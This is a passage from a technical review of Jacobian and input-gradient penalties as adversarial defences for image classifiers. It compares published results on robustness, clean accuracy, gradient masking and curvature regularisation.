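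The batch size also affects the strength of the penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes's formula adds up the cross-entropy over the images but takes one square root of the sum of all their squared norms. With *N* images of equal norm, the penalty per image is λ‖J‖_F/√N. For their batches of 128 and λ = 0.5, the penalty per image falls by 0.044 for each unit the norm falls. Hoffman and colleagues' penalty falls at a rate of 0.04 when the norm is 4, the value their network ended with, and 1.15 when it is 115, the value without the penalty. The same two values of λ can therefore have nearly equal effects or differ by a factor of 26, and at the larger norm the smaller λ has the stronger effect.

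Even this calculation holds only if both teams measured the input in the same units. Hoffman and colleagues rescaled CIFAR-10 pixels to between −1 and 1, which halves every derivative compared with a range of 0 to 1 and cuts the squared norm to a quarter. The undefended MNIST networks in the two papers had average norms of 0.14 and 32.9 at almost equal accuracy, so the papers probably used very different scales. Tuning λ afresh would be better than reusing a published value.

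### How weak was the adversarial training?

Both papers rank the penalty above adversarial training. Both cite the 2017 work by Mądry and colleagues that showed how strong adversarial training could be, but neither used its method.

In their detailed MNIST test, Jakubovitz and Giryes made the training examples with DeepFool. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so these examples lie just across the boundary, and the network can learn them by moving the boundary only slightly. This is much less demanding than training against PGD, and it gave a weak defence. With 10% adversarial images in each batch, the distortion needed to fool the network was 0.237, compared with 0.207 for ordinary training. With 50% it fell to 0.187, which made the network easier to fool than one with no defence. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had almost no effect on distortion, and on CIFAR-100 it made the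 network more vulnerable to large FGSM and JSMA perturbations.

This matters less for the combination of the two methods, where the question is whether adversarial training adds anything to the penalty. On MNIST the answer is unclear. Distortion was 0.342 with the penalty alone, and 0.356, 0.371, 0.343, 0.344 and 0.369 with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% adversarial images. These differences look like variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10 the gain from 0.0342 to 0.0603 is too large to dismiss as such variation. One possible reason is that DeepFool has to make larger changes to fool a penalised network, which makes the resulting images more useful for adversarial training.

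Hoffman and colleagues trained on FGSM examples whose size varied at random between 0 and 0.01. FGSM is a reasonable choice for perturbations that small because, as Mądry and colleagues note, the loss is then often close to linear, so a single step finds nearly the same examples as PGD. But the perturbations were too small, since Hoffman and colleagues' PGD attack on MNIST could change a pixel by up to 32/255, about twelve times the largest change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3, thirty times Hoffman and colleagues' maximum.

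On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% accuracy against their strongest PGD attack at an L∞ budget of 0.3. Jakubovitz and Giryes apparently used the same network design, and their penalised version had a lower clean accuracy of 98.44%. Neither paper on the penalty reports a result under that PGD attack, so the claim that the penalty beats adversarial training holds only for the weak versions those papers tested. In May 2019, Finlay and Oberman described the evidence for gradient penalties as mixed, and said input-gradient penalties were not yet competitive with multi-step adversarial training.

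## Can the loss of clean accuracy be avoided?

On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 percentage points in Hoffman and colleagues' small network, and by more than seven points in Jakubovitz and Giryes's network at the largest penalty weight. This loss may be unavoidable if images contain useful signals so faint that a smooth classifier cannot use them. Or it may come from how networks are trained, in which case more data or better training could remove it.

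### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a two-class task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

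Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained to maximise clean accuracy will therefore rely on the average. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class. This moves the average's mean to −0.03y, so its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The same attack can't flip the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

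Combining the features doesn't solve the problem. The reliable feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1 in 5% of clean examples of class −1 and in 95% of attacked examples of class +1. No classifier can distinguish these cases, so it gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses on them. In general, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data can't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier designed with exact knowledge of the distribution.

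The result depends on the budget being at least 2η, the gap between the two classes' means in each weak feature. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack.

Whether the loss can be avoided also depends on the attacker's norm. To produce a typical output of 1, the averaging classifier needs a gradient with an L2 norm of 0.33 and an L1 norm of 33. The reliable feature needs a gradient of 1 in either norm. A Frobenius penalty would therefore favour the averaging classifier, which keeps its clean accuracy but has no protection against the L∞ attack. Only a penalty on the L1 norm would push training towards the reliable feature and reduce clean accuracy. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, clean accuracy and robustness do not conflict, since the averaging classifier is still right 99.4% of the time.

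### How far apart are real classes?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real images are not like this. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

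| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, so no image in these sets can be within the budget of two images with different labels. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. The MNIST distance is also more than twice the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

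Yang and colleagues then prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change up to r. Their classifier scores each class by dividing the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class by r. It picks the class with the lowest score. An unaltered image has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. The scores are smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, so moving the image by r changes each score by at most 1, and no other class can score lower than the right one. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation limit.

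The argument's weak point is that separation between the measured images doesn't establish separation between all possible images. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would easily pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the allowed perturbation of 0.06. Yet no accurate and robust classifier exists for that distribution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

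Human vision is probably better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people recognise these images and small perturbations don't fool them. Prach and Lampert (2024) make this argument in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use faint signals that people ignore.

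### Where trained networks lose accuracy

Yang and colleagues argue that training fails to find an accurate and smooth classifier, if one exists, because some methods don't make the network smooth enough, while others produce smooth networks that generalise poorly from training images to test images. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and attacked them with ten-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.031. They also searched near each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change, and the last column gives the average of these ratios. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

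| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 93.5% | 26 |
| TRADES (strongest setting) | 84.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 13 |

The networks trained with adversarial training and TRADES were very robust on the training images but lost about half of that robustness on the test images, which fits poor generalisation. Poor generalisation doesn't explain the low robustness of the network trained with the input-gradient penalty, because that network was hardly more robust on the training images than on the test images. Its sensitivity was close to that of the adversarially trained network, so it probably had smaller margins.

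The penalty also lowered clean accuracy by 13.1 points. Accuracy on the training images fell by 5.1 points, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened by the other 8.0. The loss was smaller on other datasets. On MNIST, the same kind of penalty raised robust accuracy from 86.0% to 93.7% in the larger of two networks and left clean accuracy unchanged at about 99.5%. On Restricted ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by five points. Yang and colleagues weren't trying to get the best result from each method, so a milder penalty might have given a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

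They also tried dropout to improve generalisation. With TRADES at a medium setting, dropout raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller: clean accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4% and robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. Clean accuracy there was still more than seven points below that of ordinary training. Better regularisation therefore recovers some of the loss, but only a little on CIFAR-10.

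### When the penalty is too strong

With a large enough penalty weight λ, the total loss is lowest for a network that gives every image the same logits. Its Jacobian is zero and no attack can change its prediction, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time, and its cross-entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. Hoffman and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network had an average Jacobian norm of 4.0, so at λ = 0.01 its penalty was only about 0.08. At λ = 0.3, the same network's penalty would be about 2.4, which is already more than the constant network's total loss.

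In principle, a network could avoid losing clean accuracy by being flat at every training image and changing abruptly between them. Varga and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions, using a network that learned a sine curve from 100 noisy points. The network was flexible enough to represent such a step-like function, but a stronger Jacobian penalty flattened the whole curve instead. The best penalty weight reduced the squared error to a tenth of its unpenalised value, while the largest weight raised it to about 120 times the unpenalised value.

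Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, analyse what happens when the Jacobian reaches zero at the training images. Near an image x, a ReLU network's logits are exactly Jx + b, where b is an offset. If J is zero, the whole margin comes from b. Weight decay limits the length of b to some value B, so the margin can't exceed √2 B.

One experiment combined PGD adversarial training, weight decay and a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm on 1,000 MNIST images. With small penalty weights, the Jacobian norms grew during training. The Jacobians reached zero only at large penalty weights, where the network performed very badly. This agrees with the earlier λ sweeps, in which too strong a penalty made networks less accurate and easier to fool.

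Walker and colleagues also ask what the best non-zero Jacobian looks like. They limit ‖J‖_F² + ‖b‖² at each training image x and assume that the network can change its loss on each image independently. The loss is then lowest when every row of J is a multiple of x, which they call normal alignment, because any part of a row at right angles to x increases the norm but adds nothing to Jx.

The same alignment gives the largest first-order distance to a rival class. With w = J_c − J_k, that distance is

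(w · x + b_c − b_k) / ‖w‖.

The term w · x / ‖w‖ is at most ‖x‖, and it reaches that value when w points in the same direction as x. Walker and colleagues put a cap on the offset term that also excludes zero Jacobians, and prove that aligned classifiers reach the maximum. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, ‖x‖ is about 28, more than fifty times the common L2 budget of 0.5. But the formula is based on a linear approximation of the network all the way to the boundary, so we can't infer from the theorem how robust an aligned network would be.

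Alignment didn't remove the trade-off in their experiments either, since it slightly improved robustness but slightly reduced accuracy. They compared two versions of a kernel machine (a classifier that scores an input by its similarity to the training examples) on many tabular datasets. The version designed to be more aligned had an average accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 84.9% for the standard one. PGD fooled the more aligned version on 68.3% of the examples it had classified correctly, and the standard version on 71.6%.

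### Higher accuracy with little training data

A mild penalty can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce. When Varga and colleagues trained on 2,000 MNIST images, the Jacobian penalty raised a plain network's accuracy from 96.99% to 97.59%, removing a fifth of the errors. In a network with dropout, the Jacobian penalty raised accuracy from 97.29% to 97.65%, and the input-gradient penalty raised it to 97.98%. With batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals during training, neither penalty made a clear difference.

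The Jacobian penalty's largest gain was 3.6 points, on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. A regulariser that only discourages confident predictions, and needs much less compute, added 2.7 points on the same images. Most of the gain may therefore come from preventing overfitting in general rather than from smoothness in particular.

The benefit shrinks as the training set grows. On MNIST it was still visible at 20,000 images. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with data augmentation, the best penalty weight added only 0.03 points to accuracy, and a weight of 0.03 lowered it by about a point. Martnishn's layer-wise penalty was 1.29 points ahead of the average of the other settings with 3,500 training examples and 0.08 points ahead with 87,553. But it had no advantage on a set of 5,600 restaurant and shop reviews, so the amount of data isn't the only factor.

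Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern with adversarial training, which improved clean accuracy on small training sets, especially on MNIST, and reduced it on large ones. They suggest that a small training set may hold too little information for ordinary training to produce a good classifier, so adversarial training helps in the same way as data augmentation.

Walker and colleagues report that, with a Jacobian penalty, a network reached 80% test accuracy on MNIST after 329 passes through the data instead of 2,070. They trained it on 1,024 images, starting with deliberately oversized weights, a set-up in which test accuracy improves long after training accuracy.

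### Why robust classifiers need more data

As the small-data gains suggest, the smoothness from a mild penalty reduces the amount of data needed for clean accuracy. But Prach and Lampert prove that a classifier that is both accurate and robust can need vastly more data than one that is only accurate.

In this construction, every input has a number of large features that are each +1 or −1, and an unknown rule assigns a label to each combination. One further feature reveals the label, but it is so small that an attacker can erase it. Learning to read the small feature is easy and gives 100% clean accuracy. A robust classifier has to learn the rule instead, and since the rule is arbitrary, it can only guess on combinations it hasn't seen. With 22 large features, there are about 4.2 million combinations, so 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible rules,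 robust accuracy is then at most 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

The classifier in Yang and colleagues' existence proof needs the distance to the nearest possible member of each class. Using the nearest training image instead would require a training set dense enough to contain a close neighbour for every new image. Prach and Lampert estimate that on CIFAR-10, bringing typical neighbours to within an L2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

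CIFAR-10 also contains useful faint signals, as both theoretical constructions require. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 together hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only this faint part classified 85% of test images correctly. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input does, on the same part. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly and for which the Lipschitz constant guarantees that no perturbation within a given budget changes the prediction. At an L2 budget of 36/255 (0.14), this was about 9%, compared with 62% on the complete images.

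Limiting how quickly a network's output can change doesn't by itself reduce clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two settings of the same loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified. The more accurate network evidently had tiny margins, and the loss function rescaled its outputs to compensate. Clean accuracy fell only when the network was also trained to have large margins.

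Lack of capacity isn't the cause either, since the 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set robustly. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. Longer training on the same data helped much less.

### Larger networks and generated images

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) tested whether larger networks and more training data together reduce the loss of clean accuracy. They built much larger 1-Lipschitz networks and, in some runs, added training images generated by a diffusion model. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at two L2 budgets.

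| Weights | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the larger budget. Even larger networks gained more clean accuracy and lost more certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, both kinds of accuracy rose together. The largest network's clean accuracy of 92.7% is close to the 93.8% of Yang and colleagues' ordinary network, though ordinary networks also improve with more weights and data.

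These networks are smooth by construction, so the same gains may not carry over to a Jacobian penalty. The budget of 36/255 is also less than a third of the common L2 budget of 0.5, and training for a larger budget still greatly reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues' network with two billion weights reached 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for a budget of 36/255, but only 41.0% for a budget of 1.

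## Does the protection hold against stronger attacks?

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) and Hoffman et al. (2019) tested penalised networks against DeepFool, FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, among others. All four attacks use the network's gradients, which a Jacobian penalty changes directly. A penalised network may therefore resist them because adversarial examples are further from the original inputs, or only because its gradients no longer lead to the nearby ones.

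### A flat spot at the data point

Suppose a classifier has one input x, and its margin is 1 − (10x)⁴. At the training image, x = 0, the margin is 1 and its slope is zero, so a penalty on the slope there is also zero. The margin is still 0.94 at x = 0.05, but it reaches zero at x = 0.1 and drops to −1.07 at x = 0.12.

Suppose the attacker can change x by up to 0.12. FGSM multiplies this budget by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so x doesn't change. PGD stays at x = 0 for the same reason, however many steps it takes. DeepFool divides the margin by the slope, which is also zero, so it gives an infinite distance to the decision boundary. The classifier therefore looks perfectly robust at this image under all three attacks.

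A random start is enough for PGD to break the protection. At x = 0.01 the slope is only −0.04, but PGD uses just its sign, so a small slope doesn't stop it from moving outwards to x = 0.12, where the classifier makes a mistake. A gradient-free attack can succeed by trying points at random. One sixth of the points within the budget lie beyond the boundary, so at least one of ten tries succeeds about 84% of the time.

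With thousands of inputs, blind guessing rarely works, so a gradient-free attack needs a guided search such as Square Attack. Starting PGD from a random point still helps if the margin has some slope there, but it helps much less on a true plateau. If the margin stayed exactly constant up to x = 0.09 and then dropped, PGD would succeed only when it started outside the plateau, which would happen a quarter of the time.

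### Gradient masking and its signs

The flat spot is a case of gradient masking: the gradient at the image is no use to an attack, although an adversarial example lies nearby. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they examined relied on masking built into the design, for example through operations that have no derivative. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, which is the main worry with a penalty. They list five warning signs:

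- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

These signs don't catch every case, but each of them means that an attack is working less well than it should.

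Very large logits can also mask gradients. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, the cross-entropy gradient is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. Their self-tuning PGD left 79.7% robust accuracy when it maximised cross-entropy, but only 44.5% when it used an objective that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. That objective divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying the logits of the toy classifier from the earlier sections by ten leaves this ratio at 3/4.

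As shown earlier, an input-gradient penalty can encourage large logits, whereas a penalty on the logits' Jacobian discourages them. This kind of masking is therefore mainly a risk with the input-gradient penalty.

### Testing the Frobenius penalty

None of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein attacked used a plain Jacobian or input-gradient penalty. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) ran AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks trained with the Frobenius penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent at an L∞ budget of 8/255. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs at random nearby points.

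| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 epochs | 81.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, PGD at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial, FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

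The network in the last row shows gradient masking. It is more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but it misclassifies every PGD image.

The penalised networks show no such pattern. PGD fools them more often than FGSM or SPSA does, and with an unlimited budget it fools them on every image. Doubling the budget to 16/255 cuts their accuracy under PGD to 1% or less. FGSM and PGD also push the image in similar directions on these networks. The cosine between two perturbations is 1 if their directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between FGSM and PGD perturbations, it averages 0.58 to 0.67 for the penalised networks, compared with 0.72 for the PGD-trained network and 0.07 for the FGSM-trained one.

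The penalty seems to give real protection, but not much. At λ = 1, accuracy under AutoAttack is 10.0%, compared with 27.5% for the PGD-trained network, which also has slightly higher clean accuracy. The test is rough because it seems to use only about 200 images (every accuracy is a multiple of 0.5%) and its PGD-trained network is far less accurate than Mądry and colleagues'. But the 17.5-point gap is too large to come from the choice of images.

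*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019) tested the penalty against 40-step PGD attacks under L∞ budgets, on a larger CIFAR-10 network with 36.5 million weights. It used Hoffman and colleagues' random projection.

| Training | Clean | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
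| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.03 | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 42.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 0.31 | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 1.25 | 76.0% | 59.1% | 38.4% |

The network trained against small L2 attacks beats both penalised networks in every column, even though the test uses a different norm from its training. This reverses the ranking in the two earlier Jacobian penalty papers, which compared the penalty with weak adversarial training.

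The penalty helps against small perturbations. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 9.3% to 60.6% at an L∞ budget of 0.2, but only from 1.7% to 6.5% at 0.3, the budget Mądry and colleagues use.

### Does the Jacobian's pattern matter as well as its size?

Noack and colleagues also trained networks to match the correct logit's gradient to salience maps from an adversarially trained network. These maps show how strongly each pixel affects that logit. One network trained this way had 85.7% clean accuracy and kept 14.3% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255. A network trained with the Jacobian penalty had almost the same clean accuracy but kept 2.5% under attack, even though its Jacobian norms were smaller.

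When Noack and colleagues shuffled each map's pixels, robust accuracy fell to 1.9%, and it was 1.8% with maps from an ordinary network. The gain therefore depended on having a robust network to copy from, and they don't propose the method as a practical defence.

Other researchers had noticed that the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks look a little like the input image. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tried to produce this pattern without a robust network. In their method, JARN, a one-layer adaptor turns the classifier's loss gradient into an image, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to tell these images from real training images. The classifier is trained to label images correctly and to fool the discriminator. Unlike a Frobenius penalty, which limits the gradient's size regardless of its pattern,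 JARN shapes the pattern without directly limiting the size.

The theory behind JARN is weak because it relies on an upper bound. Under its theorem, the first-order distance to the decision boundary is at most the gradient's alignment with the image plus a term that shrinks as the gradient grows. Good alignment therefore allows a large distance but doesn't guarantee one.

On MNIST, the JARN network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 98.1% under 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3. The second figure should have raised suspicion, because Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached only 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack at that budget. On CIFAR-10, Chan and colleagues reported 15.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, but when Croce and Hein retrained the network with the published code, they measured 93.79% accuracy on clean images and 0.26% under AutoAttack.

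The original attack on CIFAR-10 was too weak, and masked gradients don't seem to explain the failure. Self-tuning PGD alone reduced accuracy to 2.1% with cross-entropy and 0.5% with the scale-free objective, while the gradient-free Square Attack left it at 71.4%, so the gradients were useful to an attacker.

In *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Jin and Rinard compare the network at neighbouring inputs instead of using a derivative at one point. Their penalty uses an approximate graph Laplacian, a standard way to sum differences between neighbouring points, and encourages both the outputs and the decision boundaries of a ReLU network to vary smoothly across the data. They report CIFAR-10 results comparable to existing defences with about a tenth of the computation. Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation doesn't include this method.

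### The input-gradient penalty

Finlay and Oberman make the strongest case that a gradient penalty can rival adversarial training. They penalised the squared L1 norm of the loss gradient, estimated with finite differences, and attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under L∞ budgets.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
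| Input-gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

They describe adversarial training as better by about 5%, but at 8/255 the stronger penalty is 12.7 points behind the network trained for that budget. The network trained at 2/255 also beats the stronger penalty in all three columns, though it took twice as long to train. As in Noack and colleagues' experiment, the penalty comes close to adversarial training against small perturbations and falls further behind against larger ones.

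Under L2 attacks, the penalty appears to protect better than adversarial training with L∞ attacks. With a squared L2 penalty at λ = 1, the average perturbation needed to fool the network was 0.81, against 0.74 for the network trained adversarially at 8/255, though that network's clean accuracy was four points higher. On ImageNet, the penalty raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring) from 9.8% to 47.2% at an L∞ budget of 2/255, but accuracy with the penalty was only 4.1% at 8/255.

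To rule out gradient masking, Finlay and Oberman used PGD, Carlini-Wagner, the gradient-free Boundary attack, and LogBarrier, which doesn't rely only on gradients near the original image. They kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found it for most images, but one of the other attacks found it for a significant share. The accuracies in the table already include those cases. Finlay and Oberman don't break the results down by attack, so we can't tell whether PGD failed to find the smallest perturbation more often on penalised networks than on ordinary ones.

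Finlay and Oberman's robust accuracies also look high. Their network trained adversarially at 8/255 kept 54.0% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% under 20-step PGD and 44.0% under AutoAttack. Yang and colleagues' network trained with an input-gradient penalty kept only 21.3% under ten-step PGD at almost the same budget. The networks and penalty settings differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the attacks. AutoAttack results for Finlay and Oberman's networks would help answer this.

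### A distance bound that allows for curvature

Finlay and Oberman's other evidence against masking comes from two lower bounds on the distance to an adversarial example. In one, if the margin is m and can't change faster than L per unit of distance anywhere, any adversarial example is at least m/L away. Under L∞, this bound couldn't rule out errors on even one image.

The better bound uses the slope at the image and adds an allowance ω(ε) for the error of the linear approximation. This allowance is the furthest the margin can fall below its linear prediction within a distance ε. No adversarial example lies closer than ε if

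m − ε × (slope at the image) − ω(ε) ≥ 0.

At the flat spot, m is 1, the slope is zero and the shortfall is (10ε)⁴. If we use the shortfall at that image alone, the condition holds up to ε = 0.1, the exact distance to the boundary. Finlay and Oberman use the largest shortfall over all images, which is safer but looser.

Nobody can compute ω exactly for a large network, so the bound relies on an estimate made by sampling images and extrapolating to the extremes, and is therefore not a guarantee. For the penalised network with λ = 1 at 8/255, the estimated bound allowed errors on at most 55.3% of images, but the paper's own attacks caused errors on 58.7%.

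The estimates can still help detect flat spots. At an L2 distance of 0.5, ω was 1.80 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for both the most strongly penalised network and the one trained adversarially at 8/255. The penalised network was therefore much closer to linear around the images than the ordinary one, although sampling could miss rare steep drops.

They also certified the penalised network with randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over many noisy copies of an image. Certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 was 37%, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. This certificate is rigorous, but it applies to the averaged predictions, not to the network on its own.

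### Penalising curvature

A simpler version of the bound shows how slope and curvature work together. Let g be the margin's slope at the image, and let C be the largest size its second derivative can have in any direction nearby. At distance r the margin is at least

m − g r − ½ C r²,

so the distance to the boundary is at least

(√(g² + 2Cm) − g) / C.

With margin m = 3, slope g = 3 and no curvature, the guaranteed distance is 1. With curvature C = 10, it falls to 0.53. A Jacobian penalty that removed the slope entirely would raise it to 0.77, whereas cutting C to 1 without changing the slope would raise it to 0.87. Once curvature dominates, reducing the slope further gains little.

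A useful penalty has to compare the network at two points some distance apart, because measuring the curvature only at the image isn't enough. At the flat spot, the second derivative is also zero at x = 0, but its magnitude reaches 1,200 by x = 0.1.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018) introduces CURE, a method that penalises the change in the loss gradient over a short step along the gradient's sign. The paper describes it as somewhat surprising that making networks more linear helps, because earlier work had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear.

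Qin and colleagues' local linearity regularisation goes further. As they describe it in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), training searches the budget for the perturbation δ at which the linear approximation of the loss is worst. It then adds two terms to the loss:

λ × |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · gradient| + μ × |δ · gradient|.

The first term penalises the error of the linear approximation, and the second penalises the loss change that the gradient predicts. The predicted change is zero at the flat spot, but the margin at x = 0.12 differs from its linear prediction by 2.07, so a term like the first would penalise the drop. Finding δ takes several gradient steps for each batch, so the method resembles adversarial training, though it needs fewer steps.

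Croce and Hein attacked both methods with AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table includes Mądry and colleagues' network for comparison.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE, wide residual network | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

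Both defences held up against AutoAttack. It lowered CURE's reported accuracy by less than three points, and the local linearity network was the only one of the 49 tested whose reported accuracy it didn't lower. Qin and colleagues had already attacked that network with 180 restarts of 200-step PGD. CURE is less robust than adversarial training and less accurate on clean images. The local linearity network is almost nine points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, although the two have different architectures.

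In Gomes's test, CURE and the plain Jacobian penalty at λ = 0.1 both had 77.5% clean accuracy, but under AutoAttack CURE had 33.5% accuracy and the Jacobian penalty only 4.0%. This comparison is rough, because CURE was a published defence and the Jacobian penalty was one of Gomes's simple baselines. Differences in training may therefore explain part of the gap.

### How far does the linear approximation reach?

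The argument for a Jacobian penalty assumes that the network is nearly linear out to the edge of the perturbation budget. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far this holds. They moved ImageNet photographs along fixed directions and compared the change in a network's internal features with the change its Jacobian predicted. For each image, they recorded the distance at which the actual and predicted changes first differed by more than 10% in size or direction.

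Distances here are in grey levels, where one grey level is a typical pixel change of one step on the 256-level scale. Across seven trained networks, the median distance at which the prediction failed along random directions was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels. This is about the size of the rounding error in an ordinary digital image, or smaller. Along the Jacobian's most sensitive direction, the prediction failed at even shorter distances. For four of the seven networks, the median was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the shortest distance measured.

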